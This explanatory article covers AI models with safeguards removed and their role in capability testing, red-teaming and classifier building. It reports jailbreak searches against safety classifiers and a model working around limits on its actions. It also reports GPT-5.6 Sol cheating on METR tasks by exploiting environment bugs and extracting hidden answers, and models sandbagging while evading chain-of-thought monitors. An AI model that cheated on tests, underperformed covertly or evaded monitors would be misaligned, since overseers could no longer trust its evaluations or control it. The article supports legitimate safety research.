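# Access to AI models without safeguards for testing and safety research

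## What is an AI model without safeguards?

Companies that build large AI models add protections before releasing them to the public. Some of these stop a model from helping a user do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's network. Others detect when the model takes actions that nobody asked for. An AI model without safeguards, or *unmitigated model*, is a version with some or all of these protections missing. Developers make such versions mostly to measure what a model can do and to test whether its safeguards work, and they share some of them with outside testers. These versions can range from one that answers any question to one that still refuses most dangerous requests and lacks only an outer filter, so the term means little unless the reader knows which protections were off.

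### How a model gets its protections

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is built in stages. During pretraining, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage, which produces a very large file of numbers called the model's weights. Post-training then adjusts the weights so that the model follows instructions, works through problems and behaves as the developer wants. Finally, the developer runs the weights on its servers and surrounds them with other software, which users reach through an app or a programming interface (API).

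The safeguard applied during pretraining is data filtering. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an industry body's survey of current practice, lists automated classifiers and keyword filters that remove documents about weapons development or detailed methods of attack. It also acknowledges that much of the material that would help an attacker also helps someone developing a vaccine or defending a network, so removing all of it would badly damage the model. It adds that a model can piece together a dangerous ability from documents that each look harmless, so filtering reduces dangerous knowledge but doesn't guarantee its removal.

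Developers train models to refuse harmful requests during post-training. They show the model examples of declined requests, or reward it for answers that human raters or another AI model prefer, until it learns to decline. This training changes the weights, so every copy of the weights includes it. It does not prevent every unsafe answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model family, reports that the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on its own avoided an unsafe answer on 94.3 percent of biology prompts in the most severe category. Other safeguards had to stop unsafe answers to the rest, roughly one prompt in eighteen.

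Developers add the other layers when they build the model into a product. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. OpenAI uses it, among other things, to specify when GPT-5.6 must ask a user to confirm a risky step such as a payment. Classifiers are separate programs that read requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. OpenAI runs fast classifiers on every conversation to detect biology and cybersecurity topics, and sends anything they flag to a slower reasoning model that decides whether to block the answer. A newer kind of classifier monitors the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause the answer partway through. In OpenAI's own tests, the combined system caught 94.8 percent of high-risk biology cases and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity ones.

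Account checks apply to users rather than single messages. A user who repeatedly tries to chain software exploits together may face a manual review, a stricter configuration or a ban, while a verified security professional can apply for a looser configuration. Monitoring covers longer patterns of activity, including the model's own conduct. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated monitoring of all work in which the model uses tools, to catch it acting against what its users and developers intend. Encryption and access controls protect the model's weights from theft but do not affect what the model will answer.

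Developers stack these layers because each of them sometimes fails. In one test of GPT-5.6, nearly all the protection came from the layers outside the model. OpenAI ran an automated search for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many forbidden requests, and tried the best one it found on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the attacker solved 83.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 83.6 percent for the model without a jailbreak, so the attack did not noticeably reduce the model's skill. Against the full set of safeguards, the attack succeeded on 10.0 percent of tasks in the first round and on none after OpenAI strengthened the system. That last result applies only to this attack, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, went on finding other universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours.

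### The versions that lack them

The simplest version of a model without safeguards is the *base model*, which has been through pretraining but not post-training. It hasn't been trained to refuse requests or to be useful. It continues text instead of answering questions and follows instructions unreliably, so it is a poor guide to what a malicious user could get out of the finished product.

A *helpful-only model* has the post-training that makes a model a capable assistant, but not the part that makes it decline requests. Sources differ on how such models are made. *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025) describes them as models that never had safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes them as models from which the company removed safeguards and harmlessness training. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines them by the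 result, a model that after post-training answers any request, even a harmful one. For a tester, this result matters more than how the model was made. Zhao and Dong built their own helpful-only variant from popular open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because other researchers could not access the helpful-only models that leading companies use internally.

A *reduced-safeguard configuration* is much less drastic. It uses the same weights as the public model, refusal training included, and turns off only some of the outer software. OpenAI runs its routine tests for disallowed content this way, so that a good score reflects the model's own behaviour rather than a filter that caught bad answers afterwards. This version doesn't require training a new model, and the company can turn the missing layers back on.

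OpenAI's "railfree" models are harder to classify. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of advanced AI, received both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a railfree version to test, but used the term without defining it. According to OpenAI, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested two ordinary pre-release versions of Sol and a railfree version, with OpenAI's biology filters disabled for the assessment. If "railfree" meant only that the filters were off, OpenAI would have had little reason to list the railfree version separately. It seems more likely that OpenAI also changed the weights, which would make the railfree version similar to a helpful-only model, but it is unclear how much refusal training it kept.

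| Version | Filtered training data | Refusal training | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reduced-safeguard configuration | Yes | Yes | Some or all off |
| Railfree GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Probably weakened or absent | Biology filters off in SecureBio's test |
| Helpful-only model | Yes | No | Depends on the test |
| Base model | Yes | No | None unless the developer adds them |

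The table has no column for system prompts, account checks or monitoring because they depend on where a version runs and who is using it. For example, a company can monitor a helpful-only model as closely as it likes. Data filtering, however, affects every version built from the same pretraining run, so a tester who wanted to know what the model would have learned from unfiltered text would need a model from a different run.

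A model without safeguards can exist alongside the safe version rather than being an early draft of it. Anthropic saved copies of Claude Opus 4.6, called snapshots, while training the model, which it released in February 2026. It tested several snapshots with broad safety training, several helpful-only snapshots, and the final release candidate. No snapshot was the strongest at everything. Some did better on tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, others on cybersecurity or on working autonomously. Anthropic therefore took the highest score that any snapshot had reached as a cautious estimate of what the model might be capable of.

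Expert red-teaming and uplift trials take too long to leave until the final candidate is ready. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model for dangerous help, while uplift trials compare people working with the model to people working without it. Anthropic ran both for biology on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot, meaning one with its refusals removed, while the model it would release was still in development. The conclusions apply to the released model only if the two models were about equally capable, and Anthropic cited their similar scores on automated tests as evidence that they were.

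### Safeguards from the end of training

AI companies use their models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define *internal deployment* as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They point out that the internal version may have different safeguards from the public one and wider permissions. When they wrote, in April 2025, no public evidence showed how carefully companies handled such systems.

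An *end-of-training rule* would close the gap by requiring a company to have its safeguards in place once training ends, whether or not it plans to release the model. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the evaluator METR in January 2025, gives the reasons for such a rule. It criticizes the industry for testing models as if the danger began only when they reached customers.

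The risk of theft is the reason that points most directly to the end of training. A company can take a model off the API if it proves dangerous in public use, and can shut out staff who misuse it. But once training has produced the weights, someone can steal them, even if nobody ever runs the model again. Most of the layers described above would do little against a thief. Classifiers, account checks and monitoring run on the company's servers, so a thief's copy would not include them, and Jinx shows that someone who holds the weights can remove refusal training. Preventing theft depends on security, and METR asked companies to secure their existing weights before developing more powerful models.

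METR's second worry was the company's own staff. An employee might use a very capable model for ideological or personal ends, or a handful of people might secretly decide how to use it. Refusals, classifiers and monitoring all help against this, provided the insider cannot switch them off.

The model could also do harm with no malicious human involved. METR described AI agents that pursue goals their developers never intended, sabotage research or copy their own weights to outside computers, and warned that this could happen during training as well as in internal use. In 2025 this was mostly a forecast, but by July 2026 OpenAI had paused staff access to an unreleased model that kept working around the limits on its actions, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). This was one of several such incidents that year. Training a model to refuse harmful requests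 from users does little to prevent them, since nobody had made a harmful request. Monitoring the model and isolating it from other systems matter far more.

METR's request was narrower than the rule. It wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at a minimum before widespread internal use, and to avoid developing models that their protections could not handle. It also wanted better internal monitoring, published policies on how companies manage these risks, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Stix and colleagues went further on internal use. They were most concerned about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, and wanted companies to test for it and have countermeasures ready before staff used a model. They also proposed access tiers based on need, two internal bodies to oversee deployment, disclosure to selected government agencies, and emergency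 plans drawn up with governments.

Neither document requires every safeguard to be on from the moment training ends. The end-of-training rule is the strictest reading of the two together. It combines METR's observation that the risk starts once the weights exist with Stix and colleagues' demand that protection come before internal use, and applies both to all the layers at once.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra is a step in that direction. Because of the model's hacking ability and its capacity to act alone, the company's own risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, required safeguards even for internal deployment. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored all of its tool-using work with a system that alerts people who can stop it, and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, at first with restrictions. The company also paused any work that did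 not yet comply. But the model's capabilities triggered these requirements, so a weaker model would not have faced them. The requirements are also mostly about security and oversight, and a helpful-only version of Astra could in principle exist under all of them.

The end-of-training rule in its full form would leave no such room. "The end of training" is also hard to locate when a company is testing many snapshots and retraining some of them for special purposes. For the main model, the rule might change less than it seems to, because refusal training is part of training and would already be there. The rule would mainly affect the outer layers and the side versions: the helpful-only snapshots, the railfree models, and the tests with classifiers off.

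Companies use versions without safeguards to decide how much protection a model needs. The Frontier Model Forum describes its members' usual procedure as two steps. A company first assesses whether the model has abilities that could enable severe harm. If it does, the company chooses safeguards to match and checks whether they are good enough. A rule that required the full set of safeguards before the first step would make the company build them before it had measured the danger, and then measure the danger with them in place. The rule would also hinder the earlier testing that METR has requested. A test of what a thief could do with stolen weights has to exclude protections that would not come with the weights, and a rule without exceptions would have denied METR access to the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

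## Why measure dangerous capabilities with the safeguards off?

Developers test for dangerous capabilities to find out what a model could help a malicious person do. But if a model declines to troubleshoot a virology experiment, the grader has no correct answer to mark and usually records a failure, the same result as if the model didn't know the answer. The developer can't tell from the score alone whether the model lacked the knowledge or had it and declined to help.

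Attackers can get around a model's refusals in several ways. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists jailbreaks, services that let customers retrain a company's model on their own data, and theft of the weights by outsiders or staff. If the model is open-weight, an attacker can simply download the weights. A test with the safeguards on therefore shows roughly what an ordinary user would get. It can badly understate what a determined attacker would get, which leads to a false negative, where the test finds no danger although the danger exists.

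### A worked example

In an invented example, a company gives a model 100 tasks in dangerous biology and decides beforehand to apply its strongest protections if the model scores 50 percent or more. The model refuses 80 of the tasks. It attempts the other 20 and solves 12 of them, or 60 percent. If refusals count as failures, the model scores 12 percent, far below the threshold.

It is tempting to conclude that the model's real score is 60 percent. That follows only if the model would have solved the refused tasks at the same rate as the ones it attempted. If *q* is the share of the refused tasks that it would have solved, then

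underlying score = 12% + (80% × *q*)

If *q* is 60 percent, the underlying score is also 60 percent, but if *q* is 30 percent, the score is 36 percent, which is below the threshold. The model reaches the threshold when *q* is 47.5 percent. The test shows only that the underlying score is between 12 and 92 percent.

The 20 tasks that the model attempted were probably milder than the ones it refused, because refusal training targets the most dangerous requests. If the dangerous tasks are also harder, or depend on documents that the developer filtered out of the training data, *q* will be lower than 60 percent. It could also be higher, because a model might refuse an easy textbook question that names a dangerous virus. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, describes a similar problem with scores for how harmful a model's answers are. These scores cover only the answers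 that the model gave, so they can't measure risk by themselves. The framework keeps separate scores for knowledge, refusal and harm, and never adds them together.

The 60 percent figure also depends on the assumptions that the model performed as well as it could on the tasks it attempted, and that an attacker who removed the refusals would leave the model's abilities intact.

### When refusals change the verdict

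Refusals complicate OpenAI's own tests too. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published two scores on each of four biology tests, one counting refusals as failures and the other counting them as successes. The second score is a deliberate overestimate. OpenAI treated Astra's safe but incomplete answers as refusals. The thresholds are based on how human experts performed.

| Biology test | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes | Threshold |
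|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

How refusals are counted changes the result on only one test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the kind people mostly learn by working in the field. Astra's two scores on it correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and six wrong answers. The threshold was 48 correct answers, so Astra would have had to get ten of the 16 refused questions right, or 62.5 percent. It got 86 percent of the questions it answered right, so unless the refused questions were much harder, it was above the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports the same pattern for an earlier model,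 GPT-5.4, whose score was 65 percent before the adjustment for refusals and 83.8 percent after it. OpenAI now suspects that the test has become too easy to tell strong models apart.

The same arithmetic shows when a helpful-only version is worth making. The underlying score can't be higher than the raw score plus the share of refusals. If that sum is below the threshold, or if the raw score is already above it, refusals can't change the conclusion and the ordinary model will do. A model that rarely refuses therefore doesn't need a helpful-only version for this purpose. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used the ordinary version of OpenAI's o3 as a comparison on cybersecurity tasks because it refused only 0.7 percent of them, but they used a helpful-only o3 for biology.

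This shortcut works less well the more a model refuses. A model that refused every question would get an adjusted score of 100 percent, however little it knew. Newer models may also refuse more often. OpenAI found that Astra refused notably more often than its predecessors on some of the biology tests.

Safeguards can make a model seem far less capable at cybersecurity than it is. OpenAI asked Astra to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attacker could use a software flaw. Astra completed 2.4 percent of the tasks with standard safeguards and 92 percent in a looser configuration for verified defenders. OpenAI ran the comparison to check that its safeguards didn't obstruct legitimate security work, but it also shows how a false negative could arise. Someone who took the first number as a measure of Astra's skill would have underestimated it by a factor of nearly forty.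 Even the looser configuration had some safeguards on, and in a separate test it fully completed only 3.5 percent of arbitrary cybersecurity requests.

### Publishing both results

Bowen and colleagues at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI want companies to report two kinds of test. A *pre-mitigation evaluation* tests the model without its safeguards to estimate the worst case. A *post-mitigation evaluation* tests the model with its safeguards on to show how well they work.

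Their main argument is that the two results together support decisions that neither could support alone. Suppose a model has no dangerous abilities but doesn't reliably refuse dangerous requests. The company can probably release it, but it knows that its refusal training won't be good enough for a more capable successor. If a model has dangerous abilities and refuses reliably, the company may be able to offer it through an API, but it shouldn't publish the weights and must guard them well against theft.

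Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI measured knowledge and compliance separately in four models of the time. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they estimated each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that models almost never refuse. They then measured compliance with 39 open-ended questions that sounded more like requests for help with a weapon. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70 and 75 percent on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored lower on knowledge, at about 55 and 45 percent. With so few open-ended questions, the exact numbers mean little, and the researchers offer them only as an illustration.

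They also reviewed what the leading companies had published.

| Company and model | Tested without safeguards? | Tested with safeguards? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes | None singled out; the most complete report |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, in a "low-refusal" version | No | No figure for how often that version refused |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes | No specific refusal rates |
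| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear | One vague sentence on weapons; cyber models "without guardrails" still refused |
| Alibaba, Qwen | No | A brief check of Qwen 2 | No test of dangerous capabilities |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No | No safety evaluation at all |

Outside evaluators had a similar gap. METR and the UK's testing institute had mostly examined protected versions, possibly because they couldn't get any others.

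One objection to reporting both a model's dangerous capabilities and its refusal rate is that a company needs only one convincing reason to call a model safe. If the model can't do anything dangerous without safeguards, its refusal rate seems irrelevant. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal rate still shows whether the safeguards are ready for the next, stronger model. That is a good reason to measure it, but a weaker reason to hold back the current model. Another objection is that a company may have to create a helpful-only model specially for the report, and that model could be stolen. Strict security and restricted access reduce this risk but don't remove it.

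OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting has since moved considerably closer to the proposal. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers several helpful-only snapshots, as described above, instead of a loosely defined "low-refusal" model. For Astra, OpenAI reports helpful-only results on its tests for the most severe level of biological risk. It also had SecureBio measure Astra's biological abilities with the production classifiers off, using both an ordinary pre-release version and a helpful-only one. SecureBio then tested a protected configuration, which refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3 percent of the harmless ones.

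The Astra card also clears up most of the doubt about what "railfree" means. It treats "bio-railfree" and "helpful-only" as the same thing, and it also calls the GPT-5.6 Sol version that SecureBio had tested "helpful-only".

OpenAI mostly uses different tests to measure ability and refusal, so it is hard to work out how much the safeguards lower Astra's score on any particular biology test. Scores from different evaluators are also hard to compare, because OpenAI counts refused questions as correct in its adjusted scores, while SecureBio excludes them. In the invented example above, OpenAI's method would give 92 percent and SecureBio's 60 percent for the same answers.

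### Asking experts to try it

Multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model could guide someone through a whole project, so OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to use a helpful-only model for its 2025 assessments of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The specialists created their own biological scenarios and worked through them from start to finish. They scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They also noted where the model gave real help with a step and where it offered only a less useful summary. With refusals in place, many sessions would probably have ended before the specialists learned much.

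OpenAI doesn't give the scores or the size of the panel in its description of the method, but it says the findings formed part of the overall assessment for both launches. It treated ChatGPT Agent as having High biological capability, which it defines as meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. It is unclear how much the panel influenced that decision.

The obvious weakness of expert probing is that experts have to guess what a novice would do. A novice might follow a wrong answer that an expert would notice, or never reach the useful question that an expert would know to ask. An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps novices, but it takes longer and needs many more participants. Expert probing is more useful as a check on benchmark scores, since it can reveal practical problems that nobody thought to put in a test.

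### The worst case for an open model

OpenAI needed a tougher test for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. Once the weights were public, anyone could retrain the models, and the company's safeguards outside the models would no longer apply. Wallace and colleagues took the larger model and tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

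The researchers first trained a helpful-only version, which refused almost nothing and kept its performance on general science questions. They then trained separate versions to do as well as possible in biology using a web browser, and in capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles set in practice systems. They compared the results with Chinese open-weight models and with o3, which OpenAI had rated below the High level in both fields. OpenAI has not released the retrained versions.

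In biology, the largest change came on a test of written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20 percent. The retrained model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. In separate tests run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3.

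Retraining for cybersecurity improved the model's score by less than the margin of error. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising approaches, problems that have little to do with hacking. These results are for models from 2025. A year later, OpenAI reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working exploits for both.

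OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the gpt-oss experiments and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field even after this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The experiments contributed to the decision to release the model. OpenAI also asked outside assessors to review the method and evidence, because few organisations outside the major AI companies could have repeated the work. The assessors' comments led to changes in the final training procedure.

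Wallace and colleagues were fairly cautious in testing whether gpt-oss was more dangerous than other open models. They gave gpt-oss special training and better tools but tested its competitors as they were, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. They found that it might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models. The study is less reassuring about what the most skilled attacker could eventually achieve, because its training sets were small, its tools were simple, and it did not put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The researchers also warned against relying only on comparisons with existing models, since a series of releases could each look like a small step and together reach a dangerous level.

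One side experiment suggested that the filtering had made little difference. OpenAI had roughly halved several sources of biology text for gpt-oss, but not for its o4-mini model. After both models had the same helpful-only training, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. This doesn't rule out a benefit from stricter filtering.

### Does helpful-only training change the model's abilities?

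A helpful-only model is a good stand-in for the original only if the training removed the refusals and changed little else. Bowen and colleagues checked this on five versions of Meta's Llama 3. The training reduced the models' refusal rates on a standard set of harmful requests from between 69 and 99 percent to 6 percent or less. Their scores on multiple-choice chemistry questions changed by at most two percentage points. Scores on open-ended questions changed more, falling for three models, rising for one and staying the same for another. The researchers were less confident in that measure, partly because the automated grader gave some inconsistent results.

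Astra's results also suggest that the differences are small and can go in either direction. OpenAI gave the standard and helpful-only versions three new tests of advanced biological prediction. The helpful-only model did slightly better on two and slightly worse on the third, and neither version reached the threshold on any of them. OpenAI used the standard version's higher score on the third test. This is sensible, because a company that tests only the helpful-only model may miss an ability that the extra training happened to weaken. Anthropic similarly takes the best score from any snapshot.

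### What else can distort a score

A model can answer every request and still get a misleadingly low score if testers do too little *elicitation*, the work of bringing out a model's best performance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of simulated network attacks by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the largest budget. A helpful-only model tested with too small a budget or poor tools could therefore look safer than it is. OpenAI recommends describing such results as lower bounds.

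METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol ran into a different problem, which was cheating. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

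METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

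METR had a railfree version of Sol, one without refusals, as well as the final version, but this access could not settle this question because it was unclear how to count work that the model had done by forbidden means. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model never did. METR therefore relied on other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. It judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research.

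The problem had been smaller with GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, that model's estimate fell from roughly 13 hours to 6 after human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating. For Sol, the highest estimate was more than twenty times the lowest.

A model might deliberately underperform in a test, which is called *sandbagging*, if it recognised the test and expected a high score to have consequences it wanted to avoid. Apollo Research looked for this in GPT-5.5 by creating situations in which a good result might lead developers to remove the model's knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52 percent of the samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. As OpenAI points out, this makes the good result harder to interpret. The model might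 behave differently when it doesn't recognise a test.

OpenAI then tested whether it could catch sandbagging. It instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. It checked the models with chain-of-thought monitoring, the automated review of a model's written reasoning. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor given only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. The first stage of OpenAI's production monitoring, which reviewed the full record, caught almost none from either model.

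Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result is not evidence that it sandbags on its own. But it does weaken one of the main checks on a low score. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Helpful-only training would not obviously fix this, because a model can answer every question and still get some wrong on purpose.

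## What do red-teaming and alignment research need such models for?

Once a company knows that its model could help an attacker, it has to find out whether its safeguards would prevent this. Red-teamers test the safeguards by attacking them and need several versions of the model, from unprotected to fully protected. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model has goals or habits that its developers didn't intend, so they compare versions trained differently and sometimes train a flawed model on purpose. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, so they need access to its internals but often don't need any safeguards removed.

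### Testing the layers alone and together

A strong safeguard can hide a weak one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a test of an Anthropic system that screens requests and answers using classifiers based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The model refused more than 95 percent of a set of new jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, but only 14 percent without them. Testing only the whole system would not have revealed how little the model's own refusals contributed.

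Testing one layer alone also shows whether it is improving. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Testing each layer separately doesn't show how well the layers work together. Suppose two layers each miss 10 percent of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 percent of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10 percent do. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines this overlap in Anthropic's next generation of classifiers. It compares a pair of text classifiers with a pair made up of a text classifier and a *probe*, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The pair with the probe made more independent errors, let through fewer attacks and used less compute.

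Faults can also lie in the connections between layers. In Sharma and colleagues' study, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had correctly flagged harmful answers, so one red-teamer seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a company and a government tester combined the two approaches. From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute attacked the biology safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers helpful-only models, prototypes of new safeguards and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off selected protections so they could examine the others. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, its policy enforcement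 and the training of its classifiers. Tests of the complete product were especially useful because they uncovered settings that let harmful content in or out without triggering any moderation.

OpenAI also stopped banning the testers' accounts. Otherwise, the testers might have lost them before they found a universal attack. By the end, the institute judged that such an attack required sophisticated techniques, and that developing one set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably lose the account first. The result therefore shows how well the other layers work without bans, and it overstates an ordinary attacker's chances.

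### Why testers need both ends of the range

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) model versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on a less protected version and then refine it against stronger defences. They also used helpful-only versions to score harmful answers precisely.

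Testers need such a baseline to score jailbreaks because a jailbreak can get past the safeguards and still produce a poor answer. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent under one and 32.3 percent under the other. The attack on GPT-5.6 described earlier barely reduced that model's skill, so testers can't assume that every attack reduces performance by the same amount.

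The researchers therefore compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions that scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts on the earlier classifiers. They found one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, over an estimated 1,736 hours, and no attack drew answers to all eight questions at that level. These results come from a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws and may not attract the best attackers. Experts working outside the programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version.

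A different model could serve as the baseline, but the result would not show how much of the protected model's own ability an attacker had recovered. If the substitute were weaker, half of its score would be a lower threshold, so more attacks would count as dangerous. That might be an acceptable margin of safety.

A model without safeguards cannot replace the fully protected version in testing, as the launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed. The UK institute spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the testers could not check whether the final safeguards worked.

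OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the launch version blocked every high-severity cybersecurity jailbreak found and verified in separate campaigns with outside red-teamers. This is good evidence that OpenAI had fixed known problems, but much weaker evidence that a new six-hour search would have failed.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. It accepts that the new safeguards might have been strong, and that monitoring and account bans gave further protection. To check OpenAI's claim, the institute needed a working copy of the system OpenAI was about to release, rather than a helpful-only model, and enough time to attack it again.

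OpenAI used far more computing to search its next model, GPT-5.6, for universal jailbreaks. The automated search took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. OpenAI also promised to reproduce, fix and retest any jailbreaks that people reported. The institute still found new ones, so outside testers were still needed even with a search on this scale.

### Examples for training classifiers

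Companies also use helpful-only models to build safeguards. A classifier has to learn from examples of the content it should block and of harmless content that looks similar, but a model that refuses dangerous requests is a poor source of the dangerous examples.

Sharma and colleagues had a helpful-only model write requests for each category on their list, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. They then varied the examples, for instance by translating and rephrasing them. They also had a helpful-only model generate new attacks, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise more than known attacks.

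To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Some participants extracted harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions that were at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's answers.

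The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version refused an extra 0.38 percent of real traffic and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. The 95 percent figure above comes from automated tests of this later version, so the two headline results describe different systems. Cunningham and colleagues' final system is better evidence that a practical classifier can also withstand human attackers. It refused 0.05 percent of real traffic in a month-long trial and added 3.5 percent as much computation as the earlier generation did.

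Both studies show that this way of making examples can work, but they don't show that every company needs a helpful-only version of its newest model. The examples are ordinary text, so an older model or an open-weight one could write them. A weaker model might make more mistakes or give less detail, and a classifier trained on its answers might be worse at recognising expert answers. The company can do this work internally either way, so it isn't a reason to give outsiders access.

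### Comparing versions before and after safety training

Safety training might remove a harmful tendency or only teach the model not to show it, and these can look the same if researchers test only the finished model. Testing an earlier version can show them which tendency to look for. For example, if the earlier version conceals information from its users and the finished version doesn't, researchers can check whether the concealment comes back in unusual situations or still leaves traces inside the model.

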